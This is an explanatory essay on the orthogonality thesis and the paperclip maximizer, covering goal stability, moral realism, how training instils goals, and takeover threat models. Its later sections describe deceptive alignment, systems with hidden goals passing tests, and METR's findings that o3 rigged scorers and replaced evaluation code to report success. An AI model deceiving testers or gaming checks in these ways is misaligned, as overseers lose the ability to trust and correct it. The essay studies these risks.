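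Repeated changes to its goal can leave a machine with one it would never have chosen at the start. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance and, to win each other's trust, both change their goals to give each product half weight. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. By their shared goal, war scores 100 and giving in scores 150, so the former paperclip maximizer agrees to hate paperclips. It could have prevented this if its first change had included a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goal.

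How much a machine would change its goal depends on its surroundings. Miller and colleagues think that a machine far more powerful than everyone else would keep its goal, while one with a few serious rivals would make some changes. If it had many equals and would die if it fell slightly behind them, it would give up almost everything except what helped it survive. They present this as a counterexample to the strong orthogonality thesis that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in any environment. They don't dispute the weaker thesis that each such pairing is possible in some environment. The paperclip scenario needs only the weaker thesis, because a machine that has overpowered humanity has nobody left on Earth to bargain with, though it might have had to bargain away part of its goal before then.

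Bostrom lists two exceptions that don't involve other agents. A machine may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Or it may discard part of a complicated goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. In all these cases, the machine changes its goal because doing so serves the goal it already has, not because it has concluded that paperclips are worthless.

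### What the calculation assumes

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view, see that preserving ecosystems was better by some more fundamental measure, and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal to pursue.

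This is true by definition, but it doesn't help anyone predict what a particular machine will do. Engineers who had built what looked like a paperclip maximizer might not learn which of the two goals it had until it switched or failed to switch. Häggström concedes that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

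The comparison between 10¹² and 10³ clips relies on the same assumption, that the agent has a fixed final goal and judges everything by it. That assumption is safe for some machines. If engineers write a planner that scores every option by the expected number of clips, including the option of rewriting its own objective, the calculation describes what the program does. But the calculation doesn't apply to an agent that has no such fixed measure.

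The calculation also applies only to changes that an agent chooses. A man who gets a dog to please his children may come to love it without ever deciding that loving it would serve his earlier aims. Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. A machine that knew its goal would have a reason to guard against drift, but it could do so only if it foresaw the change.

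### Revising ends

Müller and Cannon rely on the fact that people revise their goals. They add that people can contemplate changes so deep that it is hard to know in advance what life would be like after them. One example in the literature is becoming a vampire. Someone who judged such changes only by their present goals often couldn't work out whether to make them.

Standard decision theory has agents respond to new evidence by changing their probabilities, not their desires. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher O. B. Vassend, who finds it "puzzling" that the literature seems to have completely neglected the possibility of updating the utility function. According to Vassend, nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from changing its desires and keeping its probabilities fixed.

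In an expected-utility calculation, changing the probabilities and changing the utilities can have the same effect. Suppose a shopkeeper who orders umbrellas will gain 10 if it rains and lose 10 if it stays dry. If she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, the order is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. A forecast then raises her estimate of the chance of rain to 80%, which makes the order worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If she had instead kept her estimate at 50% but multiplied the utility of every rainy outcome by 1.6 and of every dry one by 0.4, the order would also be worth 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 4 = 6.

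The mathematics therefore doesn't require a rational agent to keep its goals fixed, so defenders of goal preservation can't cite it as proof that one would. But it doesn't give the agent a reason to change its goals either. The shopkeeper's new utilities reflect the forecast, not a discovery about whether umbrellas are worth selling. Statisticians have an established rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. A similar rule for desires would have to specify what counts as evidence that paperclips aren't worth wanting, and the agent's makers would have to build that rule in.

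### Learning a final goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls a version of this problem "Hume's dilemma". If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed to meet some further standard, and that standard seems to have been the machine's real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Either way, learning a final goal seems impossible. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, lists this as one of three philosophical problems for any attempt to have a machine learn human values.

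Petersen nevertheless thinks an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. He points out that even the goal of making paperclips is vague. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at once. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to work out some answers itself. This kind of reasoning may affect the goal as well as the means to it. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to value warmth and good cheer over money, he may have acquired a new final goal or found a better way to the happiness he always wanted. Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between the two.

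Petersen's solution is for the machine to judge a goal by how well it fits with everything else it believes and wants. Coherence, as philosophers call this, can guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself, so the machine can learn its final goal without having a deeper one. For example, it can't coherently have a goal that both demands and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres. It might also have to decide whether something that could never hold paper is a paperclip. If it decides that usefulness matters, Petersen observes, it will be much less threatening, because it would have a reason to keep some paper and perhaps some people to use it, though those people might be few or unhappy.

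Some Kantian philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, think that acting on a fully coherent policy is enough to make an agent ethical. Petersen finds this very controversial. He cites Allan Gibbard's reply that a Roman emperor like Caligula could try to maximize suffering and be perfectly coherent. Petersen himself argues that any superintelligence would also have certain "arcane but crucial beliefs" that, together with coherence, would be enough for ethical behaviour.

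Bostrom starts with coherence over time, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains normally, except that he never cares what happens to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and so highly intelligent.

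Petersen answers with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case. Hortense, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she may need to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. She seems to work against herself, in effect changing her final goal twice a week. Bostrom himself thinks intelligent agents have reason to preserve their final goals, and Hortense fails to do so. Some final goals may therefore conflict even with instrumental intelligence.

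This is a good argument against indifference to Tuesdays, but a paperclip maximizer wants the same thing every day, so its later selves won't object to its plans. To protect people, coherence would have to lead the machine to give weight to people's aims and not just to those of its later selves.

Using a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures a machine's goal moving through a space of possible goals until it settles somewhere. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle almost anywhere. If coherence rules out many goals but leaves several, the makers would have to start the machine close enough to a good one. At the other extreme, it could settle only on the goal that objective morality prescribes.

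### What moral insight would have to do

Moral insight would rescue us from a paperclip maximizer only if four things were true:

1. There are objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. (This is *moral realism*.)
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Knowing them would motivate it strongly enough to stop it from acting on its old goal.
4. They favour human survival.

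Häggström calls the first three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but grants that it would defeat most of his argument if it were true. If each of the four conditions had a 70% chance of holding given that those before it held, the chance of rescue would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

Philosophers disagree about the first and third conditions. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On the third condition, 41% favoured *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who truly judges an act right is thereby motivated to do it, while 45% favoured its opposite, externalism. If answers to the two questions were independent, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably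 lower.

The second condition may look easier to meet, since few philosophers now defend the view that moral truths exist but nobody can know them. A realist might add that a superintelligence should be able to discover moral truths because it would discover mathematical ones, which nobody can observe either. But a mathematician can often expose a false claim by deriving a contradiction from it, and this wouldn't work on Gibbard's Caligula, whose cruel values are consistent. A machine might likewise reason flawlessly from a bad starting point and never discover the mistake.

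### Kant, Hume and Bostrom

On the third condition, Kant and David Hume give opposite answers. Müller and Cannon, citing a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, say that for Kant, more rational or intelligent beings have better insight into what is moral and better motivation to do it. Hume thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. On his view, a machine could know that a dam was about to burst above a village and that it ought to sound the alarm, yet do nothing because it had no desire to save the villagers or to do what it ought.

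If Hume is right, the third condition fails unless the machine already has a suitable desire. If Kant is right, moral insight could destabilize the paperclip maximizer's goal, and perhaps no fully rational agent could have such a goal.

Supporters of the orthogonality thesis often appeal to Hume, but Bostrom says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. He describes three ways this could happen. The machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be very intelligent without having such beliefs. Or engineers might build a mind so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponded to beliefs and desires.

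The first of these is the most convincing. Suppose the belief that killing is wrong motivates the machine with a force of 5, while its desire for paperclips has a force of 500. Internalism would be true of this machine, and people would still die. Häggström compares the machine's dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. The addict may know that this is wrong and feel some reluctance, but he does it anyway. A Kantian could reply that the addict isn't fully rational and that a superintelligence would be. But that makes the third condition harder to meet, because moral judgement would then have to outweigh every other motive in any sufficiently intelligent agent.

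Bostrom's second possibility fits less well with his definition of superintelligence, which presumably covers moral thinking. It would be strange if such a machine missed moral facts that ordinary people could grasp. Bostrom can reply that he means instrumental intelligence, not rationality in Parfit's richer sense. A machine might have full instrumental intelligence but lack some other faculty needed to fully understand moral facts. It might not count as a superintelligence, but it could still be powerful enough to be dangerous. His third possibility is more speculative, since nobody knows whether such a mind would work.

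### An expert who doesn't care

For the sake of argument, Dung accepts strong versions of the objection's first three premises: that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act right must be motivated to do it. He still denies that the superintelligence would have to behave morally.

His argument depends on what internalism means. Philosophers have long tested it against the *amoralist*, a person who understands morality very well and doesn't care about it. An amoralist could be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives sound advice but is never motivated to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people exist, only that the professor sincerely judges that she ought to do anything. When she says "ought," she may just be reporting what others would call right.

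According to strong internalism, a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips wasn't making a sincere moral judgement. "This is not comforting," Dung writes. Calling the machine's statement insincere doesn't change what the machine will do or help us predict it.

The objector might say that a machine incapable of sincere moral judgement lacks something ordinary people have, and so isn't a superintelligence. This has some force if, as some accounts hold, amoralists don't fully understand moral words, because that sounds like an intellectual failing. Dung replies that even on these accounts the failing comes from a lack of motivation, so greater intelligence wouldn't correct it. If the objector insists on defining superintelligence this way, the dispute is again about the meaning of a word, as it was between Pinker and Russell.

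Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the one Dung grants. Some say that moral judgement motivates people only if they are psychologically normal or practically rational, and others say that competing motives can defeat that motivation. A paperclip maximizer is hardly psychologically normal, and it has a very strong competing motive.

The objection depends on the claim that understanding morality tends to make an agent care about it. This may be true of most people, who learn about right and wrong while also learning to love their families and fear disapproval. But Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples of amoralists, in which case even humans can understand morality without caring about it. A machine might learn about morality without any of the experiences that usually make people care about it.

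### Would morality spare us?

Even a machine that discovered the moral truth and obeyed it might not be safe for us. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. If that view were true, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into *hedonium*, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill us all and use the material.

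Bostrom proposes a compromise in which the machine leaves the Milky Way to us and uses the rest of the accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, for pleasure. But a machine that strictly followed hedonistic utilitarianism would have no reason to accept even this small exception, so its makers would have to build the compromise in. They couldn't do that if moral truth compelled every superintelligence to obey it, because they would then be unable to choose the machine's goals.

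Müller and Cannon accept that human extinction might be the best solution ethically, but think this would undermine the point of calling it a "risk". Dung says in a footnote that we probably shouldn't resist in that case. Both remarks are reasonable as ethics, but they don't make the machine safer for people. Most familiar moral views condemn killing everyone, so the fourth condition may well hold. But that depends on what morality requires, which neither realism nor internalism settles.

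### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Many people outside philosophy believe that intelligence brings goodness with it. Myers and Everett's 2026 paper *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies of this belief, with about 3,900 participants recruited online in the United Kingdom. The researchers registered their plans before each study.

In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI system called OmegaAI. They were told that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. People told of high intelligence expected more morality, and people told of high morality expected more intelligence. In a second study, 739 people read that either Tom or OmegaAI had gone from very low to superhuman intelligence, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning. Participants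 rated both as more moral after the change, with a larger increase for OmegaAI.

These answers might mean only that people expect an intelligent machine to understand morality better, a claim that defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about *moral competence*, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, and *moral motivation*, such as wanting to help others and be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. This definition is close to Bostrom's, and it shouldn't by itself suggest kindness.

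Participants still expected both kinds of morality to increase. In the last study, 365 people rated how much the breakthrough would change Tom or OmegaAI, on a scale from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). The table gives the average expected increase in standard deviations, where 0.8 conventionally counts as a large effect.

| Expected increase in | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
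| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

People expected a more intelligent machine to be kinder and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous. The finding about danger is the least certain, because in other studies greater intelligence either made no difference to how dangerous the AI seemed or made it seem slightly safer.

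These studies test people's intuitions rather than the behavior of machines. Myers and Everett say that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public believes. The studies also rely on short descriptions of imaginary agents and on the stated expectations of mostly British participants. Earlier research on people who enhance their own brains found the opposite pattern, in which superhuman ability made them seem less moral.

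It isn't clear where the expectation comes from. People may be applying to machines what they believe about other people, or assuming that ethical developers would make sure an advanced system behaved well. Myers and Everett think neither explanation fits all their results. In the second and last studies, the breakthrough changed only the machine's intelligence and had nothing to do with its developers' values. The finding may help explain why a paperclip maximizer seems so absurd. Many people who hear that a machine is extremely intelligent also imagine that it cares about others, even when they have just read that "intelligent" means only that it is good at achieving its goals.

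## Would real development produce such a machine?

Even if a superintelligence could have a narrow goal and keep it however long it reflected, people might never build one. The "switcheroo" complaint concerns this gap between what is possible and what people would build. The forum post that raised the complaint distinguishes three claims that people defend as orthogonality. The *weak reading* is the thesis as Bostrom stated it, which concerns only what is possible. The *strong reading* is that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so knowing how intelligent a machine is wouldn't help you predict its goals. The third claim falls between these two and is practical: a superintelligence has a substantial chance of being dangerous.

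According to the post, defenders shift from the weak reading to the strong one, which can lead to drastic conclusions. Suppose there are a billion possible final goals and people would survive only a thousand of them. If a machine's goal were drawn at random, humanity's chance of survival would be one in a million. But the weak reading doesn't imply that goals are drawn at random. Almost every way of assembling an aircraft's parts produces something that can't fly, yet factories build aircraft that fly. Even the strong reading doesn't establish such a low chance of survival, because it would also hold if 99% of machines at every level of intelligence had friendly goals.

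The thesis's name may encourage the mistake, since "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics. In an informal online poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose an answer about what is theoretically possible. These samples are too small to show how common the confusion is.

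Defenders can answer that the weak reading was meant only to remove a reason for comfort, and that the probability of a bad outcome has to come from separate arguments about how people build these machines. Chang (2026) argues roughly this way in *Architectural Wisdom*, using orthogonality to deny that intelligence guarantees the wisdom to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. Chang separately points out that faults such as flattering users have persisted while language models became far more capable. This answer is sound, but it means that nobody can cite the orthogonality thesis as evidence that disaster is likely.

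### Do intelligence and good values develop together?

If values tend to improve as intelligence grows, the weak reading could be true but hardly matter in practice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues for such a connection from biology. Animals that choose badly tend to die, so natural selection has given them internal checks that reject a bad choice before it kills them. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. These checks, called *vicarious selectors* because they stand in for natural selection, also include pain, fear and, in people, social norms. They also direct attention, so an animal notices food and danger and ignores most of the background. Knowledge and values therefore evolved together, and no animal has a separate part of its brain that computes one overall score.

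As with the wolf and the sheep, this history gives no reason to expect friendliness towards humans, and the paper itself traces wars and coups to the competition that shaped animals' values. It offers reassurance by claiming that AI systems have not had to compete for survival, and so have no drive to dominate. Pinker reaches much the same conclusion in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), but because he thinks intelligence and goals are separate, which contradicts the evolutionary argument. Even without a drive to dominate, a paperclip maximizer would take the world's steel because steel is useful.

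Language models provide a better argument for friendliness. They learn from human writing, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is what people write. But a model that predicts human writing also has to predict the speeches of tyrants and the plans of fictional murderers, so it learns to imitate many kinds of people, and later training has to select the decent ones. Chang adds that a system may learn wise-looking reasoning from human examples but fail to apply it in situations unlike those in its training.

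Another part of the evolutionary argument is that a machine with a single goal would be incompetent. Without a variety of values to determine what is relevant, it would have to examine every possible course of action. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and much else.

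The chess example counts against this argument. Chess programs beat every human player because they have good ways of telling which moves deserve attention, and they don't need a second goal to do this. The world is much less orderly than a chessboard, so a paperclip maximizer would need far broader experience to judge what mattered. But it could still learn that termites threaten wooden factories while caring only about paperclips.

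A different argument appeals to competition between machines. The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a paperclip maximizer is possible but doubts that its goal would last. The machine would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip through every revision of its understanding of physics, resist changes that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake. All this would slow its growth. If two machines started with equal resources and the paperclip maximizer lost 1% relative to its rival in each round of growth, it would have about 37% of its rival's resources after 100 rounds.

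The disadvantage may be smaller than this suggests, because a paperclip maximizer could put off making paperclips and devote everything to growth until it had no rivals left. It might also win early. If it started with ten times its rival's resources, the rival would need about 230 rounds to catch up, and the paperclip maximizer could destroy it long before then. The essay treats this as the strongest objection and replies that keeping permanent control of the world would take constant intelligence, but a paperclip maximizer would have plenty of that.

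Even if the argument from competition is right, "no love for humans follows" from it, as the essay states. In its account, the most successful machines would value intelligence itself, and they could want the same land and energy that people need. The argument also counts against friendly goals, because a machine that used 1% of its resources to look after people would fall behind just as quickly as one that used them to preserve the idea of a paperclip.

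Other contributors to these forums suggest that a kind of morality emerges in anything that pursues a goal, because it has to rank its options and decide which risks are justified. But if the machine ranks everything by the number of paperclips, this "morality" includes no concern for people. A related proposal is to give a machine so many goals that it can't quickly settle on a radical plan. If it had to examine every combination of 1,000 goals, it would face 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possibilities. But people have many goals and act without examining every combination, and a machine could presumably do the same.

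The most cautious argument in this group is Jessica Taylor's *obliqueness thesis*, which *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* uses as a starting point. Taylor holds that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. Some values depend on the agent's concepts and change with them, as de Blanc's work on ontological crises also suggests. If so, a paperclip maximizer that became much more intelligent might not remain exactly a paperclip maximizer. But its values could change in any direction, so a machine that started out caring about people might also stop caring about them.

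### Would a dangerous machine fail its tests?

Developers can test a machine before giving it any power, so they don't have to wait for good values to appear by themselves. Pinker expects them to develop AI like other technology, in small steps and with constant adjustments for safety. He notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He thinks people who predict AI disaster ignore this progress.

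In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system without common sense would fail long before it controlled anything important, because organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. They imagine someone sending a robot to get paperclips from a shop "as quickly as possible". If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

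This is a good argument against the scenario in which the machine misunderstands its instructions. But critics usually insist that a superintelligence would understand people very well, and a machine that understands its testers can pass their tests. If its goal differs from the one they intended, and it knows they would change that goal if they found out, it has a reason to behave as they hope.

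To see what testing can do, suppose developers build 1,000 systems of three kinds, in the invented proportions below, and test only their behaviour. The tests pass 99% of the systems that know how to behave and 1% of those that don't.

| Kind of system | Built | Pass the tests | Also pass an inspection that catches half of the deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the intended goal | 500 | 495 | 495 |
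| Lacks common sense | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| Has another goal and understands the tests | 100 | 99 | about 50 |

The tests remove nearly all the systems that lack common sense. But deceivers, the systems with another goal, make up 10% of the systems built and about 17% of those that pass. Inspecting the systems' internal workings would reduce the 17% to about 9%, even if it caught only half of the deceivers.

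Narayanan and Kapoor regard this problem, which specialists call *deceptive alignment*, as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a system, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on safeguards outside the system, such as financial controls and human approval of important decisions. These are real advantages, but the argument now depends on how well people can detect a machine's goals, and no longer on the idea that a dangerous machine would reveal itself by its stupidity.

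In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can only test a machine safely while it is too weak to defeat them, but need it to remain safe once it is strong enough to do so. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reject the sharp line between these two stages. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which developers can find and correct faults.

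How much this middle stage would help depends on whether developers could see the machines' faults. A machine that waited until it was certain of winning would give no warning. But a long series of imperfect machines would probably include some that overestimated their chances and acted too soon, and developers would learn from those failures what to look for. They would then have to avoid training later machines merely to wait longer.

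Testing also protects people only if organizations do it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that the least cautious users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. It also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Neither system is close to a machine that controls the world's factories, but the examples weaken the claim that a system must prove itself before people rely on it for anything important.

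Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and further measurements resolved the question. A speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and people had good reason to keep watching the asteroid until those measurements came in.

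### How training gives a machine a goal

The robot in the shop has the goal its owner stated. Modern AI systems acquire their goals, if they have any, in a less direct way:

1. Developers start with a neural network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers with more or less random values. These numbers determine how the network responds to any input.
2. The developers give the network a task and score its response. A language model first gets a better score for predicting the next word in human texts more accurately. Later, people may rate its answers, or a program may check whether it has completed a task.
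3. A procedure called *gradient descent* estimates how a small change to each number would affect the score, and adjusts the numbers to improve it.
4. The developers repeat the process a vast number of times.

Nobody writes a goal into the network. If it develops one, it does so because the goal helped produce behaviour that scored well. Many other goals could produce the same behaviour and score equally well, just as Yudkowsky's two rules for recognizing a smile both fitted the same labelled pictures.

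Suppose developers train a machine to order an office's stationery, and reward it when a sensor shows that the cupboard is full and the staff say they are satisfied. The machine might come to want the staff to have what they need. It might instead want the sensor to show a full cupboard, people to say they are satisfied, or as many paperclips as its budget allows without drawing complaints. All four goals could lead to the same orders as long as the sensor works, the staff are honest and the budget is small. If someone later gives the machine control of the sensor, only a machine that cares about the reading for its own sake will tamper with it. If someone removes the budget and nobody can complain, only the machine that wants paperclips will order them without limit.

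Rewarding a program for useful steps can also lead it to pursue those steps for their own sake. A program learning to play the video game Minecraft might almost never finish the game by chance, so developers may reward it for exploring and gathering materials as well. It could then keep gathering materials it no longer needs.

A machine that understands its own training might behave well only so that its developers won't change it. Its good behaviour would then be compatible with almost any final goal, including making paperclips. But the machine would already need to have that goal and be able to plan ahead, so this possibility doesn't explain where the goal came from.

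Developers can reduce the number of goals that fit. In the stationery example, they could include some weeks when the sensor is broken and reward the machine only if the staff get their supplies. Gradient descent also finds some of the remaining goals much more easily than others, and the intended goal might be among the easiest, particularly for a network that has already learned a great deal about people. However, developers can't safely include a situation where the machine really could overpower them, so they have to hope that the goal it learned elsewhere will hold there too.

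Yudkowsky and Soares write that there are "many possible goals that could cause an AI to enjoy role-playing niceness". Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could explain this, including a plot to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot we assume the coworker is being generous. Barnett and colleagues are right that counting possible motives doesn't show how probable each one is. But our confidence in the coworker comes from long experience of people, who have similar brains and upbringings, and it isn't clear how much of that experience carries over to a trained network.

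The two sides also disagree about whether training resembles evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes and produced people who love ice cream. This result would have been hard to predict from what natural selection rewarded, and they think the goals of trained machines will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, since someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will usually condemn it too.

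This is a strong reply to the comparison with evolution, but it doesn't remove the basic uncertainty. Gradient descent can adjust every number in the network, but it does so according to a score that depends on what the network does. Children also inherit social feelings that help their upbringing work. The comparison with upbringing gives some reason to expect that a machine's goals will resemble what its developers rewarded, but not that the two will match in every situation the machine could bring about.

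In this account of training, as in Yudkowsky's version, the problem is an unintended goal rather than the badly worded order of the factory story. The developers may want exactly the right thing, describe it well and test for it, and still produce a machine that pursues a different goal. The complaint that nobody would ask for a universe of paperclips no longer applies, because the goal can arise without anyone requesting it. But an unintended goal needn't be simple. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI's preferences to be complicated, so even on their view the literal paperclip maximizer is a poor prediction.

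### One goal or many habits

An unintended goal is most dangerous in a machine that plans everything around that goal. Such a machine will take whichever action best serves its goal, even one unlike anything it has done before. But training rewards behaviour, and it might instead produce many habits, each suited to a certain kind of situation.

A system trained to write computer programs may understand that, in theory, taking over the world would give it more time and computing power to finish a program. A planner that wanted only to maximize the chance of finishing would have a reason to try. But a system with the habits of a good programmer would start writing code. It wouldn't act on the argument for world domination, just as most people can follow a clever argument for doing something outrageous without doing it.

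According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a language model builds its answer a few words at a time, choosing words that are plausible in the context rather than selecting every step to serve a final aim. If someone asked it to design a system that maximized paperclip production, it would suggest machinery and materials. The paper puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero, except perhaps because it had read about Bostrom's thought experiment. Zero is too low for a system that chooses its words partly by chance, but a habit of giving sensible answers would probably block most monstrous ones.

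A system that acted from habit would also be very unlikely to take over by accident. Suppose a takeover required 20 unusual steps in the right order, and a system with no plan had a 1 in 10 chance of taking each one. Its chance of completing all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. A planner would choose the same steps because of their outcome, so the fact that they are unusual would offer little protection.

People who expect planners argue that difficult tasks will eventually require them. Habits work well in familiar situations, but a machine that has to design a new drug or run a company for a year will meet problems its training didn't cover. If developers reward only the final result, gradient descent will strengthen whatever produces it, which often includes looking ahead and choosing effective means. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that training a system to maximize a single objective over a long period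 is especially likely to cause misalignment. They mention a program that learned to drive a racing boat in circles, hitting the same targets for points and never finishing the race. But they think systems trained this way would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

Their prediction is plausible for a system that learns a trick as crude as driving in circles, since such a system would be useless for anything else. It is less convincing for a system that finishes the race most of the time and cheats only when it can go unnoticed. Customers would find that system useful, and developers would have a reason to keep making it more capable.

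Humans rely on both planning and habit, so their example doesn't settle the dispute. Putting people on the Moon required years of deliberate planning, but experienced drivers and doctors often act well without working out the consequences. People also rarely devote all their planning to one end. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* observes that human goals tend to broaden as people learn more, so that an urge to explore the next valley can become a wish to map the radiation left over from the early universe. A trained machine might similarly plan very well for many purposes without ever combining them into a single goal.

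Such a machine wouldn't be a paperclip maximizer, but it could still do harm if it habitually carried on with tasks regardless of who objected. Developers could also unintentionally make it more like a single-minded planner. If they repeatedly kept the version that completed the most long projects and discarded versions that stopped to ask questions or turned to other concerns, they would select for persistence.

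## What current AI systems do when they know what was meant

Developers already train AI systems by rewarding them for completing tasks, so researchers can check whether these systems do what people wanted or only what scores well. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing the intended task, like a student who steals the answer sheet. None of the systems in these experiments is a superintelligence, and a system that cheats on a task doesn't necessarily have a lasting final goal. But its behaviour can help show whether a system that understands a task will do it as intended, whether it will take instructions too literally, and whether its failures come from steadily pursuing one wrong goal.

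### Cheating despite understanding the task

The program that drove a racing boat in circles is poor evidence on these points. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the program had no general knowledge of what the game's objects stood for or how people meant the game to work, so it couldn't know that it was cheating. Language models can explain what their users want, yet METR found several of them cheating on its tests.

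Most of its examples come from o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. In one test, METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. A scoring program would compare the routine's output with the correct answer and measure how long the routine took. o3's routine found the answer the scorer had already worked out and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a function the scorer needed to measure the time properly, so the routine appeared correct and almost infinitely fast. In another test, o3 replaced the code that evaluated its solutions with code that always reported success.

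METR asked o3 ten times whether one of these plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so not every case involved a system that could recognize that it was departing from the user's intention.

Changing the instructions made little difference. METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of several additions to the prompt. o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when the prompt told it to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

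These results count against the premise that a machine which knows what its makers meant will do what they meant. It is less clear whether o3 represented the user's intention while planning, because METR asked about that intention only afterwards. o3 may have recognized only when asked that its plan conflicted with what the user wanted. The reasoning that o3 wrote before acting is better evidence. OpenAI used a METR classifier to search this reasoning for signs of cheating, and METR then read the passages with the highest scores. They contained much the same plans that o3 described in its answers, so the cheating was deliberate in the sense that o3 reasoned its way to it.

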